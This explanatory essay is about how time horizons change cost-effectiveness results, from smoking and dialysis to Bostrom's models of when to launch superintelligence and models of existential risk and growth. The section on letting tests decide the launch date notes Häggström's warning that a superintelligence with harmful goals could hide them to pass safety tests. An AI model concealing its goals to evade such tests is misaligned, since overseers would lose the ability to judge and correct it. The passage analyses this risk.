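The choice of time horizon can also reverse a result, and smoking is a clear example. Smokers have more disease than non-smokers of the same age, but non-smokers live longer and need care in old age. Barendregt and colleagues compared these effects for the Netherlands in *The health care costs of smoking* (1997). They used separate life tables for smokers, non-smokers and the existing mixed population, then modelled how health spending would change over time if every smoker quit.

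Health care for smokers costs up to 40 per cent more than for non-smokers of the same age. Yet total health care costs in a population with no smokers would be 7 per cent higher for men and 4 per cent higher for women than in a mixed population of smokers and non-smokers. If all smokers quit, spending would fall at first because fewer people would be ill. After 15 years it would be higher than if they had kept smoking, because more people would have survived to old age.

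A finance ministry would therefore expect quitting to save money over ten years but to cost money over a long enough period. Annual spending rises in year 15, but quitting becomes a net cost only later, once the added spending exceeds the earlier savings. Discounting delays that point further or may prevent it altogether. Barendregt and colleagues accept that quitting could still be financially favourable with a reasonable discount rate and evaluation period.

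Other studies contradict the Dutch result. *The health, financial and distributional consequences*, an analysis of tobacco taxes in Lebanon, cites estimates that smokers have higher lifetime health costs than non-smokers and that quitting reduces these costs in the long run. The Lebanese analysis does not test this itself, because it leaves out the care that quitters receive in their added years.

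A European model also seems to support the case for savings. *Development and application of an economic model (EQUIPTMOD)* estimates discounted lifetime health costs of £9,602 for an English smoker who quits within a year and £14,563 for one who does not, a saving of £4,961. The model shows savings in the Netherlands too. But *An examination of user costs in relation to smokers*, which applies the model to an English stop-smoking service, attributes the savings to fewer cases of diseases caused by smoking. If the model counts only those diseases, it can't show whether quitting would still save money after including the quitter's other care. In that case, part of the disagreement with Barendregt and colleagues may come from the accounting boundary.

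Helping people quit can still be good value, because cost-effectiveness counts the health people gain as well as the spending that Barendregt measured. Over two years, the English service, Quit 51, costs £58,736 per QALY, because it has already paid for advice and medication but few of the quitters would have become ill or died by then if they had kept smoking. Over a lifetime, the health gain rises from 1.5 to 23.4 QALYs per 1,000 clients, and the service is highly cost-effective. A short horizon can therefore make quitting look good for a budget but bad for cost-effectiveness.

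The effect of counting more costs can also depend on the time horizon. Lomas, Asaria and colleagues (2018) used records from 94,966 English patients with stable coronary artery disease to model a hypothetical treatment in *Which Costs Matter?*. The treatment cost £250 a year and cut the risk of events such as heart attacks and strokes by a fifth. Over short horizons, it looked cheaper when all health care was counted than when only heart disease care was, because the wider count captured more of the savings from preventing illness. Over 20 years, the wider count made it look more expensive, because patients lived longer and needed other care.

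Over 20 years, the ICER was £28,626 with only coronary costs and £29,485 with all costs, both below the £30,000 threshold that Lomas and colleagues used. But counting all costs lowered the probability that the treatment was cost-effective from 70 to 56 per cent, partly because the ICER was closer to the threshold and partly because total health spending varies more than spending on one disease. A committee that wants to be reasonably sure before it approves a treatment might therefore decide differently.

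### Official rules

NICE revised its manual several times in 2025 and 2026, but its list of updates records no change to the rule that excludes unrelated costs. In practice, analysts differ in which costs they count. Lomas and colleagues reviewed 19 economic evaluations, from several countries, of heart attack treatments. Five counted only coronary disease, eight counted all cardiovascular disease and six counted all health care. In their own model, a broader reading of "related" gave a slightly lower ICER than a narrower one because it included savings from prevented strokes.

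In 2016, the Netherlands began requiring analysts to count unrelated medical costs. That year in the United States, the Second Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine, an expert group whose advice is influential but not binding, recommended counting all future costs, including non-medical ones. The first panel had not recommended this in 1996. Mokri and colleagues found that, by 2022, only Dutch and American guidance explicitly called for counting unrelated medical costs.

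De Vries and colleagues report that Sweden adopted the widest rule and then dropped it. In 2013, the guidelines required analysts to count everything survivors consumed, medical and non-medical, minus what they produced. After criticism from the public and patient groups, the 2015 and 2017 versions required only related medical costs and added production. Van Baal and colleagues write that Swedish guidelines had "always" recommended counting unrelated medical costs, which conflicts with this account of the later versions.

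After the retreat, Sweden counted survivors' production but not most of their consumption, as many other countries do. This favours treatments for people of working age, but it may be easier to defend in public because it doesn't count a pensioner's food as a cost of saving their life.

The European expert panel that split almost evenly on unrelated medical costs had 26 members in total, but only 19 took part in the first round and 16 in the second. Van Lier, Bosmans and colleagues (2017) had invited 110 experts for *Consensus-based cross-European recommendations for the identification, measurement and valuation of costs*, and a recommendation needed 67 per cent agreement. Supporters said that analysts should count these costs when a treatment significantly extends life, and opponents said that the calculations needed too many assumptions. A separate committee of four then settled the question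 by unanimously recommending that analysts count them for treatments that extend life.

The experts agreed more on other future costs. All of them wanted to count related medical costs, and support for counting food, clothes and housing fell from 39 per cent in the first round to 19 per cent in the second. The panel met in December 2014 and January 2015, before the Dutch rule and the American recommendation, so it is weak evidence of what European economists think now.

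### Dialysis

Even a free drug can fail the test for patients on dialysis. Suppose, for illustration, that dialysis costs £30,000 a year and that a year on dialysis is worth 0.6 QALYs. A £3,000 drug that adds one year of life would then cost £33,000 in total, or £55,000 per QALY. If the manufacturer gave the drug away, the figure would still be £50,000 per QALY.

Making the drug more effective does not help either. If it added five years instead of one, it would produce five times as many QALYs but require five times as much dialysis. The cost per QALY cannot fall below the yearly cost of dialysis divided by the quality weight, unless the drug also improves quality of life or saves money elsewhere. At a £25,000 threshold, a year on dialysis is worth £15,000, so the manufacturer would have to pay the health service £15,000 for every year the drug added.

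Van Baal and colleagues use the example of statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that are very cost-effective for some patients but sometimes not for people on dialysis. Some economists have called it unethical to include the cost of dialysis in such an evaluation. Van Baal and colleagues see two reasons why refusing the drug would be troubling. People with kidney disease are already worse off than most and may deserve special consideration. Refusing a small group a treatment that everyone else can have could also be divisive and conflict with the idea of universal coverage.

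They again reply that other patients lose health as a result. In the example, £33,000 would produce 1.32 QALYs elsewhere at £25,000 per QALY, while the dialysis patient gains 0.6. This is a good reason to show a committee the full cost, but it does not settle how much extra the committee should pay for people who are already badly off.

The health service has partly answered that question by providing dialysis. If it pays £50,000 per QALY to keep these patients alive, a free drug that extends their lives offers the same benefit at the same price. Paying for dialysis but refusing the drug would be odd, unless the service now thought it was paying too much for dialysis. But this is a reason to raise the threshold for these patients, not to leave dialysis out of the calculation.

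Under NICE's general exclusion, analysts still have to count costs related to the condition they are evaluating, so the problem remains. For a kidney drug, those costs would ordinarily include dialysis. NICE therefore lets a committee consider a second analysis without the background care costs, alongside the standard one, when a treatment extends the lives of people whose existing care is expensive or would not normally count as cost-effective.

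Under the manual, the committee should consider how far the result depends on things other than the treatment's own costs and benefits, and whether the NHS already provides care that would fail the usual test. It should also consider whether the expensive care is separate from the direct consequences of the treatment, so the cost of treating a drug's side effects, for example, can't be removed. Finally, it should consider whether a commercial solution, such as a lower price, would address the problem. A lower price would not help the dialysis drug in the example, which fails the test even when it is free.

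The second analysis has the inconsistency that Morton and colleagues criticised, because it counts the years that dialysis makes possible but not their cost. The £3,000 drug would appear to cost £5,000 per QALY. A drug that cost £15,000 for each added year would come out at £25,000 per QALY, although the health service would be paying £75,000. The provision is still better than a rule that always removes these costs, because the committee sees both figures and has to justify its choice. But the manual doesn't say how much weight each figure should have, so two committees could reach different decisions about the same drug.

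## Does delaying advanced AI still pay when deaths during the delay are counted?

The largest harm from delaying superintelligence is hard to estimate, because it consists of deaths that a superintelligence might have prevented. In a working paper, Bostrom weighs the 170,000 deaths that already occur each day against the chance that a system launched too soon kills everyone.

Bostrom counts only people alive today, and only the length and quality of their own lives.

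### Launching now or never

In the simplest version, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties and live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

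(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. For instance, a launch with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately still gives people 140 years on average.

More generally, the highest risk at which a launch still raises life expectancy is

1 − (years without superintelligence ÷ years with it)

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent, because those 60 years would count as 120.

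Bostrom later said he meant only that life expectancy goes up at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a 97 per cent risk was "acceptable". The misreading is understandable, since his table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

### Counting only the first decades

Nearly all the benefit behind the 97 per cent limit arrives centuries from now. Bostrom sets no cut-off, but his two death rates are enough to work out what one would do. The figures in this part do not appear in his paper. If the hazard rate is a constant m, the average number of years a person lives during the next T years is

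(1 − e^(−mT)) ÷ m

On average, people live 15.7 of the next 20 years at a hazard of 1/40 and 19.9 at a hazard of 1/1,400. Over that period, a successful launch therefore adds about four years and a failed one takes away almost 16, so the limit drops to 21 per cent.

| Years counted | Average years lived without superintelligence | After a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching adds years |
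|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.7 | 19.9 | 21% |
| 50 | 28.5 | 49.1 | 42% |
| 100 | 36.7 | 96.5 | 62% |
| 500 | 40.0 | 420 | 90% |
| No cut-off | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |

Someone who puts the risk at 30 per cent would therefore refuse to launch on a 20-year horizon but agree to launch on a 50-year one. The horizon changes the limit less in absolute terms when the promised gain is small. If superintelligence raised life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 7 per cent over 20 years, 25 per cent over 100 and 33 per cent with no cut-off.

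NICE's lifetime horizon would support counting every year here too. A 20-year horizon leaves out 24 of the 40 years that the average person would lose from a failed launch, but 1,380 of the 1,400 they would gain from a successful one. Nobody has any evidence about death rates in the year 2500, which is the argument for a cut-off. A probability expresses that doubt better, because a cut-off treats the first 20 years as certain and gives later years no weight.

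### Would people really live 1,400 years?

One reader, commenting on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, called the 1,400 years arbitrary and pointed out that a million years would have favoured an immediate launch at almost any setting. Bostrom agreed that he had "picked somewhat arbitrarily". He had wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, because some opponents of AI had suggested otherwise. He added that his fuller models, which give later years less weight, do not always favour an immediate launch, even if people could live for a billion years.

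One of those models gives each extra year of life a little less value than the one before, using a curve from research on how patients value survival. The curve is fairly gentle. If it is applied to plain years of life, a person would refuse an even chance of dying now or doubling their remaining years, but would accept if winning multiplied those years by a little more than two and a half. If 40 and 1,400 years were certain lifespans, the same curve would lower the 97 per cent limit only to 93 per cent.

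Another reader asked who would receive the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for centuries, the average would hardly change. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would be 77 per cent. If only one person in a hundred got 1,400 years, the limit would be 25 per cent. The average does not show that in both cases most people would run the risk and gain nothing.

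The same arithmetic applies to doubts about whether the medicine would work. A one-in-ten chance that a safe superintelligence extends everyone's life to 1,400 years also gives an average of 176 years, so a person who is sceptical of life extension but counts all years equally would still gain from a launch at any risk below 77 per cent. On a 20-year horizon, the limit for the same person is below 3 per cent. The conclusion depends much more on how much weight distant years are given than on how likely they are.

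### How long to wait

Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes the risk falls by a constant percentage each year and asks which launch date would give people the most years of life on average.

His answer comes from comparing the gains and losses of waiting one more year. Let p be the current risk, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ the present death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. It is easiest to measure everything in full lives of 1,400 years. Waiting gives people the year itself, which is m₁ of such a life, and it raises their chance of surviving the launch by r × p. The cost is that a proportion m₀ of them die during the year and lose a 1 − p chance of a full life. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two sides are equal:

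m₁ + r × p = m₀ × (1 − p)

which means that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

For example, if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk falls to 19 per cent. That takes eight months from a starting risk of 20 per cent and more than nine years from 50 per cent. The table gives the formula's launch point for several rates of progress and the waits from the forum version of Bostrom's paper.

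| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

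(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Both very slow and very fast reductions in risk favour an early launch. If a starting risk of 50 per cent falls by 1 per cent a year, waiting a year improves the odds of survival by only half a percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people die before they can benefit. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, it reaches 5 per cent after one year and 0.5 per cent after two, so waiting longer gains little. The longest waits are justified when the risk is high and falls slowly, but still fast enough to outweigh the deaths during the delay. Discounting usually lengthens the waits further.

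With progress of 10 per cent a year, by this measure the best time to launch for people now alive is when there is still almost a one-in-five chance that the launch kills them all.

### How many people die while they wait

Bostrom's death rate is too high for judging short delays. A constant hazard of 1/40 a year gives the right average remaining life expectancy, but it implies that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, or 205 million in a world of about 8.2 billion. The actual number is 62 million, or about 0.75 per cent, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die much later.

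This error does not affect the 97 per cent limit, which depends only on life expectancy, but it makes a large difference to the timing. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to 6 per cent instead of 19. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, the best wait is about 11 years instead of eight months. The 11-year estimate is somewhat too long, because today's population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise. Still, it suggests that the short waits in the table are due in good part to a death rate three times the real one. The same error makes the 21 per cent limit for a 20-year horizon too high.

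Bostrom tests what would happen if death rates changed around the time superintelligence became possible. In his example, the system is five years away, the risk is 80 per cent today and falls by 5 per cent a year until then, and safety progress speeds up once the system exists. At his usual death rate, the best pause before deployment is 2.2 years. If ordinary mortality fell to 1/1,400 at that point, the best pause would be 7.4 years, or 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3 per cent. If mortality doubled, the best pause would be 1.3 years.

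Such a medical advance can affect the best date before it arrives, if people expect it. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would carry about the same risk of death as a delay of under ten years does today. However, he thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely, because new medicines need long trials, whereas AI systems just short of superintelligence could quickly help people make biological weapons or start a major war.

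Several readers objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence, although he accepts that this could considerably delay the best launch date. Bostrom replied that research on ageing had made slow progress, that less advanced AI might speed it up, and that this was another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, but he gave no probability. This matters because the comparison between launching and not launching assumes that people would keep dying at the present rate without superintelligence.

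### Pausing after the system exists

Researchers may make faster progress when they have the actual system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the years before anyone can build a superintelligence and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. In the first stage, researchers have only weaker systems to study, and the risk falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year. Once the system exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with the research. He assumes the risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

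At these rates, the first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk by 48 per cent. Before the system exists, when the risk falls by only 5 per cent a year, the same cut would take 12.7 years. At the actual death rate, about 80 million people would die in 1.3 years and 780 million in 12.7 years.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to build superintelligence quickly and then pause before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away by default, the risk today is 50 per cent and safety research reduces it by 5 per cent a year until the system arrives. If developers could speed up the work without limit, the best plan would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and deploy it 18.7 years ahead of schedule. Higher risks make speed less attractive. When the system is five years away and the risk is 95 per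 cent, the best plan is to keep to the five-year schedule and then pause for another five years.

The lengths of these pauses depend closely on the assumed rates of safety progress. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's tables last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes safety progress slows. Assuming a fast period of five years would often make the best pause longer. Nobody knows how long the fast period would last, or whether there would be one, because nobody has yet had a superintelligence to make safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a later paper that cites Bostrom's, examines uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

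The case for speed also assumes that developers who hurry lose only the safety progress of the years they skip. If a rushed project produced a more dangerous system, or left rivals so close behind that no developer could stop without falling behind, the advantage of the late pause could disappear. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead. That lead is too short for a 1.3-year pause unless its competitors also agree to stop.

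Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, work might move to less careful developers, computing power might build up during the pause and make later progress more abrupt, or a temporary ban might become permanent. One critic in the forum discussion replied that most of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would have to cover hardware and research as well. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the list as an argument against pausing in general, but governments can choose only among pauses they can enforce. Bostrom also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

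### Letting tests decide the date

A fixed date is a poor plan if researchers can learn how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models this with seven possible levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely at the start. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, and the system fails it with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests are good at identifying a system with a 95 per cent risk, because it fails almost every time, but they are much worse at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

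If developers follow the test results, they launch early after several passes and wait after several failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, where later safety progress is faster, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. The overall benefit is at most about 4 per cent, which Bostrom attributes to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

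The tests could also be less reliable than he assumes. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a superintelligence with harmful goals may understand its situation well enough to hide them. Dangerous systems would then pass more often, and a run of good results would justify less confidence than it does in his model.

### Old and young

Bostrom's formula can be used to calculate separate launch dates for the old and the young, though he does not do this himself. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date for someone with ten years left to live is about four months away, when the risk is still 48 per cent. For someone with 60 years left, it is almost 13 years away, when the risk has fallen to 13 per cent.

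A successful launch of advanced AI would not make the next few years safer for healthy people in their early twenties, because they already have the death rate it would bring. If they cared only about how long they lived, they would do best to wait until their death rate had begun to rise with age or the risk from AI was close to zero. The case for hurrying comes from older and sicker people, but averaging over the whole population makes it appear to apply to everyone.

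Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. An opposing view holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little, so the young stand to lose more from a risky launch than the old stand to gain. Bostrom replies that long life seems unattractive now mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value the time they have, but it is weaker evidence that they would value another thousand years or take a large risk to get them.

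### What people want besides more years

The most serious objection is that people care about more than how long and how well they themselves live. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, wrote that people also want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end, and that counting QALYs misses this. He added that in the comparison with surgery, a planner decides and the patient has no say.

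Bostrom answered that he was examining one moral view among several and would not endorse it as the whole truth. He argued that concern for relatives can favor either delay or speed, since grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want to hurry for their grandparents'. That is plausible for love of particular people, but not for the wish that humanity should continue, because nobody has a similarly strong opposite wish to offset it. Bostrom accepted that this wish belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, which he had put off. He also replied that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it.

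Haggstrom finds this kind of answer too convenient. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it. He also thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life. In his view, superintelligence should be built only if a solid majority of the world's population consents. He offers no survey to support his guess about the risk people would accept, but Bostrom's models contain no evidence on the point either. Bostrom infers what people should want from how they value ordinary years of life.

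A reader who recreated the basic model showed that even a little concern for others changes the result. He assumed people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The chance of extinction at launch would drop from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, by Bostrom's formula for the falling risk.

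Even that estimate of the sacrifice is probably too high, because the reader used the same death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. At the actual rate, far fewer people would die during the 11 years, and a wait of that length would be close to the best choice even for people who cared only about their own survival.

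## Does a longer time horizon reverse the case for slowing technology?

Slowing technology means that more people die of ordinary causes while they wait, and that humanity stays exposed for longer to existing dangers such as nuclear war. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress can therefore make an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or does similarly complete and permanent harm) more likely in the next few decades but less likely overall. So an analyst might favor slowing technology when counting only the next 50 years, but favor speeding it up when counting the next 500.

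### State risk and transition risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the distinction between state risk (which builds up over time) and transition risk (which comes with each new step) to AI development. A model already in use could act against its developers' intentions in any month, which is a state risk. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, carries a transition risk. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged unless safety improves in the meantime. A pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but the models already in use still carry state risk.

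Natural events contribute very little to state risk. McAleese uses Toby Ord's estimate that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. He guesses that a year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, which is about 10,000 times the natural risk over that year. An argument against delay that is based on state risk therefore has to rest on dangers people have created, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

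### Why speed can lower the total

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the yearly hazard at that level, cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−X). In words, cumulative risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. If progress is twice as fast throughout, the world spends half as long at each level and X halves. The hazard may rise sooner, but it also passes sooner.

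This works only if the hazard eventually falls fast enough for X to be finite. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress can't prevent it. A permanent halt also makes catastrophe certain, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

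An invented example shows how the time horizon changes the answer. Suppose that technology passes through two stages, with a catastrophe hazard of 0.1 per cent a year in the first and 1 per cent a year in the second, after which humanity is safe. At the present speed each stage lasts 50 years. Cumulative risk is 50 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.55, which gives a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe. At double speed each stage lasts 25 years, and the chance falls to 24 per cent.

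| Chance of catastrophe by | Half speed | Present speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 25 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Year 50 | 5% | 5% | 24% |
| Year 100 | 10% | 42% | 24% |
| Year 200 | 67% | 42% | 24% |

Doubling the speed of technological development raises the risk over 50 years from 5 to 24 per cent. The two risks are equal after about 72 years, and over 100 years doubling the speed looks safer than leaving it unchanged. Half speed looks safest at year 100, because the world has only just left the safer stage by then, but it is the most dangerous choice in the long run.

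A reader of Aschenbrenner's draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) noticed the same pattern in its graphs, where faster growth appeared to raise extinction risk over the first 100 years. Another reader replied that if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth may never materialise. In the example, if superintelligence settled humanity's fate in year 60 however fast technology advanced, the risk before then would be 14 per cent at the present speed and 24 per cent at double speed. But faster progress would probably also bring superintelligence sooner, so assuming a fixed date overstates the case for slowing down.

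In slides for a January 2025 talk on *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in their basic model, concern for the short term, rather than the distant future, can justify slowing technology. Yet people who care most about the distant future often favour caution about new technology.

### When faster progress raises the total

In the two-stage example, faster technology brings safety forward. Suppose instead that safety arrives in year 100 however fast technology advances, perhaps because rival governments need that long to learn to cooperate. Doubling the speed of technology then starts the dangerous stage in year 25 and makes it last 75 years, which raises the risk of catastrophe from 42 to 54 per cent. Halving the speed cuts the risk to 10 per cent, because the dangerous stage would not begin until year 100, when safety arrives.

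Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme counterexample of their own. The hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now, so a given level of technology becomes safer over time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 per cent chance of survival, but if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and humanity has none.

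The basic result also requires all technologies to speed up together. If only the dangerous ones arrive sooner, the dangerous stage again lasts 75 years and the risk is 54 per cent. If only the protective ones arrive sooner, so that safety comes in year 75 instead of year 100, the risk is 26 per cent, which is almost as good as doubling the speed of everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may do more good than changing the pace of all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly suggests that if AI could soon transform the world, even a few years of favouring safer technologies could be quite valuable.

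A pause in frontier AI is an uneven slowdown of this sort. It delays one dangerous technology, and any protection that technology would have brought, but doesn't slow research on viruses or weapons as much. We therefore can't use the model of balanced progress to judge whether such a pause would be wise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

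### Risk that rises with speed

Transition risk further weakens the case for speed. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, each new technology is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Developing the same technologies sooner doesn't change how many there are, so speed has no effect on the total risk. Stopping for good does lower it, because the remaining technologies are never developed.

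Faster progress increases risk if running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence. This could happen if researchers had less time to learn from one result before starting the next experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Without any policy response, faster progress lowers total transition risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

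Trammell and Aschenbrenner's current position is more qualified than the simple model suggests. The December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster development raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. Above it, people have to choose between higher consumption and lower risk.

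Adding transition risk to the two-stage example shows what the revised claim allows. Suppose that transition risk adds T to cumulative risk at the present speed, and that it doubles when the speed doubles (ζ = 2). At v times the present speed, the total is

0.55 ÷ v + T × v

which is lowest when v is the square root of 0.55 ÷ T. If T is 0.2, the safest speed is about 1.7 times the present one. If T is 1, it is about three-quarters of the present one. The safest speed is never zero, because the state risk would then build up for ever.

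2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business blog, concludes from the revised paper that caution should mean steering technology rather than slowing it. This doesn't follow, because a positive growth rate can still be lower than today's, and nobody has measured how much of the risk depends on speed.

The danger that would remain if progress stopped is also uncertain. One reader of the 2019 draft took Ord's estimate of about 19 per cent for human-caused risk over the next century, removed the parts due to future technology, and was left with between 0.3 and 4 per cent. Trammell replied that most of the 19 per cent comes from developments later in the century. He guessed that if today's hazard is equivalent to 1 per cent a century, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 per cent, because existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate would remain.

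These numbers are compatible, and together they give another reversal. Suppose that continued progress means a single 19 per cent risk followed by complete safety, while stopping means a risk of 0.8 per cent a century for ever. Stopping then carries less cumulative risk for about 2,600 years and more after that. With the reader's range, the switch could come after 500 to 7,000 years. An argument for progress that relies on such a long horizon needs good evidence that progress would eventually bring lasting safety.

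### Can wealth buy safety?

Technology could also lower risk by making people richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk, for example by banning risky products or paying for systems that detect pandemics early. As people get richer, an extra pound matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more, so they will give up more for safety.

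How quickly this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses 1.5, a standard figure in macroeconomics. At that value, people whose consumption is twice the level at which life is barely worth living would value a year of life at about 0.8 times their yearly consumption. If their consumption quadrupled, they would value a year of life at about 3.7 times their new yearly consumption.

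At first the planner accepts new dangers because more consumption is still very valuable. Later, spending on safety grows fast enough to reduce the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries grow richer. People who expect growth to improve the future also have more reason to protect it now.

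In the simulation, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and rises for about 25 years before falling. Humanity has a 65 per cent chance of lasting survival. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, standing still for ten years and then carrying on would lower it by about 0.6 points. A ten-year delay that made one dangerous technology safer by even a few percentage points would more than offset this loss. Delaying AI alone would also not stop all other progress.

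The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that γ is above 1. At 1 or below, the hazard never falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting survival. The second is that as technology advances, a society can reduce the hazard by keeping its consumption constant and spending the entire gain on safety. That seems reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but less obviously so for a weapon that a small group could build cheaply, since money may not buy an adequate defence.

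The planner also chooses safety spending optimally, given how much it values the future. Real policy may be much worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the world gives up far more than this for safety, because the estimate leaves out the cost of regulation and of work mainly aimed at other goals, such as preventing smaller disasters. But they accept that bad policy can weaken or overturn their result. They argue that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

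Competition could produce such a failure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks. In the model, firms in markets above a critical size race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier, but it can raise or lower the danger depending on the size of the market. A richer society may want more safety and still not get it if the firms making the decisions are afraid of losing the race.

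### What is one avoided catastrophe worth?

The value of preventing a catastrophe now also depends on later dangers, even unrelated ones. In a *Guest Post* on an Oxford ethics blog, the philosopher David Thorstad begins with Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation, but extinction would also destroy everything that might have come later, which is why many philosophers consider preventing it overwhelmingly important. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this reasoning fails when the risk of extinction remains high.

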